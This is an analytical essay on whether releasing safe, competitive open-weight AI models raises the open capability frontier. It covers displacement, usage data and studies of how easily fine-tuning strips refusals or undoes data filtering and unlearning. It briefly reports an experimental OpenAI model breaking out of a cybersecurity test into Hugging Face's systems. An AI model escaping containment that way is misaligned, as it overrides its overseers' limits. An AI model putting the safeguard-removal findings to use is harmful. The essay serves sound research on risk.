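# Does releasing competitive safe open models advance the open frontier?

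## The plan to displace unsafe open models and the objection to it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Meta's Llama are examples. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed, so people can use them only through a service run by the developer or one of its partners. The gap in ability between the best open-weight models and the best closed models has narrowed to some months, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about what to do. Some want developers to release open-weight models that are both safe and good, so that users choose them over the less safe ones now in wide use. Others object that such a release also raises the highest capability available for download, including to people who mean harm.

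### Weights, downloads and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them by training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending. They can run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they ask. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, and share the altered copy. People have ordinary reasons for wanting to do these things. They may need a model that works in a neglected language or drafts legal documents well, or they may have data too sensitive to send to another company's servers.

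They may also need a model that does not refuse. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

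Journalists often call these models "open source", but strictly that term requires releasing the training code and information about the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required data information. Many open releases also have licence conditions. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, whose licence requires larger companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Such licences can influence what businesses do, but they do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded the model.

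Closed and open-weight models differ most in the safeguards their developers can keep in place. Every request to a closed model passes through computers the provider controls. The provider can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen both requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer's only lasting safeguards are in the weights, mainly trained refusals and gaps in knowledge left by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Whoever runs the model decides whether to add filters or monitoring. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), developers keep some operational control at every level of access short of releasing the weights, and lose it once they release them.

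A developer also cannot take back a release. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch to it. People who want the flaw will keep the old version.

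### The displacement plan

The case for releasing a safer model anyway starts from the premise that people will use some free model whatever safety-minded developers do, because free models are cheap to use and users can adapt them. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Michael Frank of the Wilson Center, an American policy institute, reports that the AI assistant company Lindy dropped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for DeepSeek's V4 Flash to save money. Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher who works on making such models safer, gave a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, whose full title includes the word "inevitable".

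Most of the capable free models now come from a few Chinese laboratories. American ones exist, among them Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but they do not set the pace. Mozilla looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many different models, and found that in August 2026 eight of its ten most-used models were open-weight and seven of those eight were Chinese. (The ranking covers only traffic that goes through OpenRouter, so it misses people who run a model on their own hardware or go straight to a developer's service.)

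The plan also assumes that these models are less safe than they could be, and there is some evidence for this. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described an evaluation that placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, a few months behind the leading American models on capability and far behind them on safety. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer cite independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) and also easier to hijack.

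If all this is right, releasing a safer free model of similar quality could do some good through displacement, which means that users choose the released model over a less safe open one.

Simon Hedlin (2026) gives a full statement of the plan in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He grants that users can often remove an open model's guardrails easily and that no "kill switch" exists, but he thinks an American withdrawal from open models would make matters worse because Chinese models would spread unopposed. He argues that closed American models could not stop that spread, since they often cost more and companies cannot modify them or run them in-house. Because American developers lead in safety research and have an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, he expects them to be better at removing dangerous capabilities from a model and at building guardrails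 that resist removal. New releases would then spread those methods around the world.

Hedlin has three proposals for getting there. The largest is an advance market commitment, in which the government publishes criteria for performance and safety and promises a fixed payment to any American laboratory that delivers an open-weight model meeting them. He estimates this would take tens of billions of dollars, because investors hesitate to fund a product whose maker gives it away. He also wants some federal agencies to prefer secure American open models when they buy. Finally, he wants the leading closed laboratories to consider selling distillation rights, which would let open-weight developers train their models directly on the outputs of the best closed ones. He wants these measures to produce *frontier* open-weight models, good enough to compete with the Chinese ones, and the objection concerns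 that goal.

Gupta, Fuller and Speer, writing for the Manhattan Institute, propose a bargain instead of a subsidy. In their view, developers build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. The leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, in part because they fear distillation by competitors. These laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbor from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats without facing legal action for collusion. Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant it only to laboratories that release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

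### Safety reasons and national reasons

Both proposals combine two reasons for displacement, safety and American leadership, which makes the plan hard to assess. If a French laboratory released an excellent and unusually safe open-weight model, someone who wants displacement for the sake of safety should be just as pleased as if the model were American, but someone who wants American leadership should not be. An American model with poor safeguards should please only the person who wants American leadership.

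Sorted this way, Hedlin's hope that better guardrails will be widely used is a safety reason, as is the finding that current Chinese models are easy to jailbreak. The Manhattan Institute authors' concern about Beijing's content rules and their aim of keeping China from dominating open-weight AI are reasons of national competition and political freedom. One of Hedlin's arguments belongs to both groups, because its goal is safety but it works only if the models are American. He thinks China would agree more readily to safety standards for open models if the United States had its own frontier open models that would be subject to them, since otherwise an American proposal might look like a pretext for holding back China's industry.

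In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that the risk of Chinese access to users' data depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. If Sacks is right, this risk supports neither side of the dispute, because an American company that hosts a Chinese model itself doesn't need to replace it for that reason.

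Much of the wider support for American open models is economic. In July 2026 more than a hundred companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. Most of it concerns access, lower costs and avoiding dependence on a single supplier. The signatories also make a safety claim, that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws that a closed developer might miss, but they admit that developers can't control weights once they are released. Frank's case is economic too, and he thinks that people overstate the dangers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recommends faster innovation as the answer to Chinese models and warns that a ban would invite retaliation. The objection concerns only the claim that a strong American release would reduce risk, so a reader could accept all of these economic arguments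 and still raise it.

### The objection in five premises

Displacement mostly helps people who use a model as they find it. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and such users would be better off with a model that resists hijacking. Their greater concern is the small number of highly motivated people who would remove the safeguards and put what remains to use. For those people the released model's good behaviour is irrelevant, and its capability is the whole attraction. Written out in full, the objection runs:

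1. To displace its rivals, a release must be about as capable as the best free model, or better.
2. Such a release raises the open frontier, meaning the highest capability available in any open-weight model at that time.
3. People can remove its safeguards, so the gain in capability is available for misuse.
4. Other developers would not have reached that level with a free model about as soon.
5. The harm of having the capability earlier exceeds the harm that displacement avoids.

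If all five claims are true, the release does more harm than good. The argument needs every one of them, so a defender of the plan has to refute only one. The argument applies to particular releases and is not a case for banning open weights. A person could accept it for a model with strong hacking abilities and reject it for a small translation model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends roughly this approach, in which the case for openness depends on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context.

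Suppose a laboratory releases a free model in January that finds security holes in software better than any earlier free model, and a rival would have released an equally good one in May. The January release brings the capability forward by four months, which is its *time advance*. The fourth premise is that the time advance is more than trivial. The fifth compares what misusers do with the extra months against the good that comes from using the safer model, which could continue well after May.

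Critics of the objection most often dispute its fourth premise, mainly by arguing that the capability would have been freely available anyway. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, argues that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Frank likewise expects foreign open models to stay available regardless of American policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay from August 2026, reports the popular version, that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Risk specialists make a related point about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. By the standard in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds very little marginal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap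 and accessible elsewhere.

A second reply is that a release may put a capability on the open market early, but rival open models soon catch up. If "soon" means days, this also amounts to denying the fourth premise. If it means several months, the reply is compatible with the fourth premise and bears on the fifth instead, because a short head start leaves less time for harm. The first reply needs evidence of what people could already get on the day of the release, or were about to get anyway, and the second needs evidence of how quickly other developers follow. At least the gap between open models and the closed frontier is short on the latest figures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December.

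The remaining premises also have critics. A defender of the plan can deny the first, since users also choose models for price, size or a dependable release schedule, and a model might therefore displace rivals without outperforming them. A critic of the second could reply that a release that only equals the best free model does not advance the frontier.

Hedlin hopes for sturdier guardrails and for models without dangerous capabilities, which in effect denies the third premise. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes the usual case for that premise, that the model evaluators test may be reasonably safe, but bad actors will use a different one with the safety features stripped out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, think technical safeguards can help, together with new standards and a better-prepared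 society. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves it unclear how effective such safeguards will ultimately be.

The signatories of the July letter answer the fifth premise by arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. In their view, the same early capability that helps an intruder also helps the people repairing the software, so the harm counted in the comparison is smaller. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, answered within days. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to put in place.

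## What counts as advancing the open frontier

A release that only ties the best free model satisfies the objection's first premise but doesn't advance the open frontier, so there is a gap between the first two premises. To close it, the objector has to show that users leave a model only for a better one, or that a model can advance the frontier without a higher overall score.

### Two measures of an advance

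A release advances the open frontier if it makes the best available open model better than it would have been without the release. Comparing the best open model the day before a release with the best one the day after gives the wrong answer if another developer was about to publish an equally good model anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so any claim about an advance includes a guess about what other developers would have done.

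There are then two ways to say how large the advance is:

- The *level advance* on a given day is the highest free capability with the release, minus the highest free capability without it.
- The *time advance* for a given level is how much earlier that level becomes free with the release than without it.

Suppose the best open model scores 100 on some test, and other developers raise that top score by 5 points a month. A lab now releases an open model that scores 110.

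| Months after release | Best free score without it | Best free score with it | Level advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 5 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 115 | 115 | 0 |

The level advance starts at 10 points and reaches zero after two months. The time advance is two months for a score of 110 and one month for 105. It is zero for 100, which open models had already reached, and for 111, which the release doesn't reach.

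The time advance is usually the more useful number for assessing the objection, because the fifth premise is about what misusers do in the extra months, and a point on a test doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. But the same lead in points can last for very different lengths of time. The 10-point lead would last one month if the free level rose by 10 points a month, but five months if it rose by 2.

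In practice, scores also rise in jumps. If the average pace stays at 5 points a month but the next free model comes out after three months with a score of 115, the release at 110 holds its full 10-point lead for three months, and even a score of 101 becomes free three months early. If the laboratory had published the same model the day before its rival, the time advance would have been one day. The time advance therefore depends heavily on when the release falls between other people's releases, as well as on the model itself.

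### Domain, hardware and price

A single score doesn't show that models are good at different things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about four months behind closed ones overall, but six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven in a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The leading open model can also differ by subject. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. At the time, Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which now leads open models overall.

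It therefore makes more sense to speak of a separate open frontier in each domain, and only some domains matter much to this objection. An open model that translates poetry better than any earlier one advances the frontier in translation, and hardly anyone would object. An overall index averages harmless skills with dangerous ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, warns that an average can completely hide one test on which a model behaves very differently from its peers.

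Hardware matters in a similar way, because few people own a machine that can run a trillion-parameter model, even when it is free to download. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model of any size scored ten points above the best one that fits on one server and twenty-three points above the best one for a single graphics processor (GPU).

In the toy case, that last gap means the best free model scores 100 but needs a large cluster, while the best one for a single GPU scores 77. A laboratory then releases a small model that scores 100 on one GPU. The overall frontier doesn't move, but for people limited to one GPU it jumps by 23 points, which at 5 points a month is a time advance of more than four and a half months. How much this helps misusers is less clear. Hardware isn't a firm barrier, because anyone can rent a server by the hour, but renting costs money and requires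 an account with the company that owns the server. A person with a GPU at home avoids both. Even without such a release, the wait might be short, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year.

Running costs matter in much the same way as hardware. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An equally skilled model that cost half as much to run would score the same on tests of skill, but the same budget would pay for twice as many attacks.

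### A tie, a method and a lead in coding

Under these definitions, a model that ties the leader in every dangerous domain, on the same hardware and at the same price, does not advance the open frontier. It can still help a patient attacker, though, because two models with equal scores may solve different tasks. If each solves 60 out of 100 tasks and 45 of those are the same, someone who tries both solves 75. This matters most where a person can easily check whether an attempt worked, as with breaking into a computer. Adding a tied model probably still helps less than releasing one that scores 75 by itself.

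A laboratory can advance the open frontier by publishing a training method, even if it keeps its weights private. The level advance is zero on the day of publication, because there is no new model to download. But if the method lets a rival release a model scoring 110 after one month instead of two, publication has brought that level forward by a month. The with-and-without comparison captures this effect if it includes what other developers do afterwards. Lambert notes that many Chinese laboratories build on each other's published ideas, so this case is realistic.

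A model that leads only in coding is the hardest case to settle, and Amazon's Ergo comes close. Amazon (2026) released Ergo's weights on 1 December, describing it as a fast, cost-effective model for software engineering and for agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The natural comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for 27 days by then. In the table below, the overall score comes from Raschka, who used an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Amazon published the other figures.

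| Measure | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 323 | 337 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public coding test) | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public coding test) | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 |
| Minutes per AI SWE task | 14.3 | 21.7 |
| Cost per AI SWE task | $1.41 | $1.58 |

Ergo did not advance the open frontier on the overall index, because a better model was already freely available. It is also well behind on science. Of the twelve benchmarks Amazon lists, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open score on eight and Ergo has the best on four. Three of those four are Amazon's own, and on the fourth, FrontierSWE v2, Ergo leads GLM-5.3 by only 1.3 points. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) describes a separate ranking of agents in which Ergo is fourth among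 open models.

Whether Ergo advanced the frontier in coding depends on how far one trusts Amazon's private test. Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of training, so it considers them the most objective measure it has. This reasoning has some merit, because developers can train towards public tests. According to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Chinese open-weight laboratories concentrate on benchmark scores slightly more than comparable closed American ones do. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's public scores overstate its ability, Ergo may be better at coding. But a company would also see a result like this, even with no leaked test questions, if it built a model for the kind of work its own engineers do and then tested it on that work. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

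If the private test is right, Ergo's level advance is 6.8 points. The same Amazon table also gives a rough estimate of its time advance. GLM-5.3, from August, scores 44.3 on AI SWE, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, scores 58.6. A straight line through those two scores reaches Ergo's 65.4 around the middle of December, about two weeks after Ergo came out. This estimate is very crude because it uses only two models, from different laboratories, and leaves out Kimi K3, for which Amazon gives no score. If the next strong open release comes in February, the time advance is over two months.

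Ergo's lower price is also a modest but real advance for anyone limited by money. Each solved task costs about $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with Kimi K3.1 Pro (cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved), so a fixed budget solves about a quarter more tasks with Ergo.

General impressions of quality can also differ from benchmark scores. Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on a set of benchmarks that Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) chose for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. A lead or deficit of a few points on an average is weak evidence of whether the frontier moved.

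### Whether displacing rivals requires leading them

If users always chose the strongest free model, another model could displace it only by matching or beating it. Lambert and Brand (2026) make a similar claim in *The ATOM Report*, which tracks about 1,500 open models. They found that Chinese models held only a small lead in performance but a very large one in use, which they attribute to users of open models choosing the best one by default.

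In recent traffic on OpenRouter, a cheaper open model was used far more than the most capable one. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the week to 22 November 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 65 trillion of them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). It belongs to the Flash line, which Lindy chose to save money. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open model, came eighth with 4.07 trillion, about a sixteenth as many, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026).

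An American model that was much further behind also did well in the same week. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the nine most used models. In Amazon's comparison, Nemotron solves 4.1% of the AI SWE tasks and none of those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. It comes closer to Kimi K3.1 Pro on professional office work, scoring 78.7 against 89.0. Its users presumably give it simpler jobs, for which another model's lead in programming is irrelevant.

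Token counts favour cheap models, which people run in bulk, but spending is distributed differently. The largest category of spending on OpenRouter is writing code to a specification, where Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1% of the money, second only to the closed Claude Opus 5.5 with 22%. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) estimates that open-weight models earn about 15% of the dollars on the platform and that their share of tokens overstates their economic weight about threefold. So people with demanding, valuable work pay for capability, while the much larger volume of routine work goes to cheap models that are good enough. Volume probably matters more than spending for displacing models on safety grounds, since an easily hijacked model is a risk in routine automation too.

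#### Price

It is hard to say how much price itself affects use, because two estimates differ more than tenfold. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. It concludes that being cheap isn't enough. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin et al., 2025) estimated that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly over 10% in the short run.

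The first estimate compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price. The second tracks the same open models across hosts and days, so quality stays nearly constant, but some of the response to price may come from customers who move to a cheaper host of the same model. Neither estimate measures how many people would leave Kimi for a cheaper and slightly weaker rival. Price plainly matters in the choice between open and closed models, where Demirer and colleagues find open models about 90% cheaper at equal intelligence. A 10% price gap between two open models, such as Ergo's, is a much weaker reason to switch.

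#### Size, licence and origin

Model size has a clearer effect. Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, while the strongest open models have hundreds of billions or more. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded as many times as all the models from six organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. Automated software tests inflate these counts by downloading small models repeatedly, but even after a large correction, a great many people would still be using models far below the frontier.

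Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 six months after release, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored about 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. Chinese models led the capability rankings throughout, so both American models did well without being the best available, though their size class had fewer popular models than DeepSeek's. Leading models can also score well. Z.ai's GLM-5, the leading open model when it came out, scored about 20 after a month.

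Lambert and Brand infer from the American figures that models from the United States are relatively popular. Their origin may be part of the reason, but its effect is hard to separate from those of licensing and convenience. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a licence with few conditions, whereas some of the strongest Chinese models restrict large commercial users. Lambert notes in his lecture that Google also moved its Gemma models to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, described in his newsletter as a wild success. But Meta's Llama 3 led the field under a more restrictive licence, so a permissive licence isn't required.

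When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models, 17% said performance wasn't good enough. More of them named computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%). The question was about open models in general, not how developers choose between them. Still, a model developer that wants its safer model widely used could gain a lot by making it easier to run and easier for companies to approve. Those improvements would not make a copy with its safeguards removed more dangerous.

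#### Models that were merely good enough

Llama 4 shows the risk of releasing a follower. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and checked how many came back. Some models kept a loyal early group, but no monthly group stayed with Llama 4 Maverick. They think this happened because it never looked like a frontier model for any valuable job and went straight into the "good enough" market. Lambert and Brand report the resulting fall in Meta's share of tokens among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

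A follower can have many users without having loyal ones, but it has to do some job well for its price. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also lacked loyal early users, yet it was among the most heavily used models in the study, at about 15 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek's users also came and went, and some returned after trying alternatives.

A new model also needs people to try it, which is getting harder. Lambert describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", with most releases getting hardly any. He adds that people often install an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. Request data in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) fit this, since the old DeepSeek-V3 and R1 still drew the most requests in May 2026. This habit makes a safe model hard to displace if it is adopted early, but it does the same for unsafe models already in use, so a new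 release mainly competes for new projects.

A model can also be widely used without displacing others. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that some new models take customers from rivals while others, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, mostly add new demand. Use of open and closed models both rose after DeepSeek released R1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). If Ergo attracts a hundred thousand developers who would otherwise have used Claude, it has displaced no unsafe open model. Ergo is too new to know where its users will come from.

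### The usable range

Some models seem to be good enough for many people to choose, yet no stronger than what is already free. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Much of the demand for open models comes from routine automation, users with small machines and cautious corporate buyers, and the evidence on price, size and ease of use suggests that a follower can win much of it. The second premise can be false for a release aimed at these users.

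The range is narrow for people who want the best free coding agent. They spend heavily, move to new leaders quickly, and have little reason to switch to a model a few points behind. A developer probably has to lead in coding to win them over, and coding skill overlaps with skill in finding and exploiting security holes, so the objection mostly holds for this group.

Staying inside the range also takes continued work. In the toy case, a free model that scores 98 is 2 points behind the leader on the day it comes out and 17 points behind three months later. A developer would have to keep releasing models just below the frontier as it moves. It would also have to check each model separately in the dangerous domains, on small hardware and for cost, because a model can trail the leader overall and still be ahead in one of these areas. Ergo is 14 points behind on the overall index but may be ahead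 in coding, so it would pass a check on the overall score and might fail one on coding.

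## What remains when the safeguards are removed

Ergo may have a small lead in coding, but that would help misusers only if they can get past the model's safeguards. The objection's third premise is that they can, which depends on the kind of safeguard. Filters and monitoring run outside the model, while trained refusals and the effects of data filtering (keeping hazardous material out of the training data) come with the weights. Refusals only affect which requests the model answers, and further training can undo them. If the model never learned the hazardous material, removing its refusals should uncover much less.

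### Filters and refusals

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that anyone running an open model can trivially disable its filters. Refusals take more work to remove, but not much more. Developers add them late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows, so removing them leaves that knowledge in place. OpenAI tested this on its open model, gpt-oss, while deciding whether to release it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further until its refusal rate on unsafe requests was near 0%. Its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same.

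A model's score can greatly understate its ability if its refusals are intact. One of OpenAI's tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology and web browsing, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Some of the gain came from the extra training, so the released model's hidden ability was above zero but below the final score.

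Most misusers don't have the internal methods OpenAI used, which were its best, but they don't need them because other people have already removed safeguards from open models and shared the results. *Open Technical Problems* reports thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. In August 2026, the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a startup called Abliteration released a version without the built-in refusals, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). The company offers it for offensive hacking, among other uses, and says it keeps the original's reasoning, coding and agent skills. That is a seller's claim, but it fits what OpenAI found. The model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the company could apparently choose which limits to keep.

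CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes a pilot benchmark in which models had almost no guardrails left after someone had removed their refusals. Bengio and colleagues report in their November 2025 update that modified open-weight models have become the most common image generators used to make AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People who lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards can therefore often download a copy with the safeguards already removed.

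Researchers have tried to build a sturdier safeguard than refusals through "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose a dangerous ability altogether. But Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse these techniques by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Safety training applied after a model is built seems to hide the knowledge without erasing it. Even changes made for harmless purposes can expose it again, which matters because companies routinely adapt open models to their own work.

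For hacking, there may be no refusals to remove. The original gpt-oss never refused anything in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. These were puzzles and simulated networks, which look a lot like legitimate training exercises, so a model might still refuse a request to attack a named hospital. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government institutes, also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

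### Keeping the knowledge out

The third premise is therefore true of a release protected only by filters and refusals. Filtering the training data is a more serious answer to that premise. If a developer could leave out the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, it could publish a model that competes with the best in ordinary use but gives misusers little extra when they remove its safeguards.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch on different text. Each model had the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. To filter the text, the researchers listed terms common in documents about dangerous biology. The strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used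 a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to bioweapons work. The questions are harmless in themselves, but always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

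The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke those added protections but did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

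#### Later tests

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a similar result with medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted a model that was ignorant of medicine but still good at biology. They blocked out individual words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Discarding whole documents only reduced performance on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

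In their experiment, the filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This result goes against the common worry that a model ignorant of a subject can't recognise the requests it should refuse.

In both this study and the next, filtering had more effect on larger models. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to filter a leading model, but the largest model in either study had 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

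*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and someone might misuse them to design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest size to the largest, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

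However, most of the average loss in the largest model came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The family that includes influenza showed almost no loss, so the filter would barely affect someone interested in flu.

#### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues also trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost ability. The most expensive case took $47 to $79 of computing time. By the usual rule of thumb, that is less than 0.5% of the computing needed to train the same model from scratch. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

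That estimate doesn't contradict the earlier result. Ten thousand steps is far more than the few hundred that undo other protections, but on a small model it takes only hours on a couple of GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues say it isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands.

The same attack would cost more on a leading open model. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, attacking a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost roughly $20,000. This estimate is very rough. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would lower the cost, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover, which would raise it. A cost of $20,000 would stop most individuals but not an organised group. OpenAI's study assumed an attacker who could spend over a million dollars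 on computing. Only one group needs to pay, because it can post the restored model for everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues think the better obstacle is the data, because restoring dangerous knowledge requires a good collection of it. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create and cover only fairly harmless material. A real weapons collection would take more expertise to assemble. This argument seems right for knowledge that is scattered or secret, but it is much weaker for viral proteins, since Maiwald and colleagues took theirs from a standard scientific database.

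#### Supplying the missing knowledge

Someone trying to misuse a model can also skip the extra training and give the model the text it lacks. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A protection added after training helped against this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

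This is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them after reading the passage. The test therefore doesn't show that the model added anything to the passage. As they note, someone who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it without the model. A model that can read fifty papers and work out something none of them states is a more serious problem. Filtering removes facts but leaves the general reasoning ability that a better release brings.

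#### Half a filter

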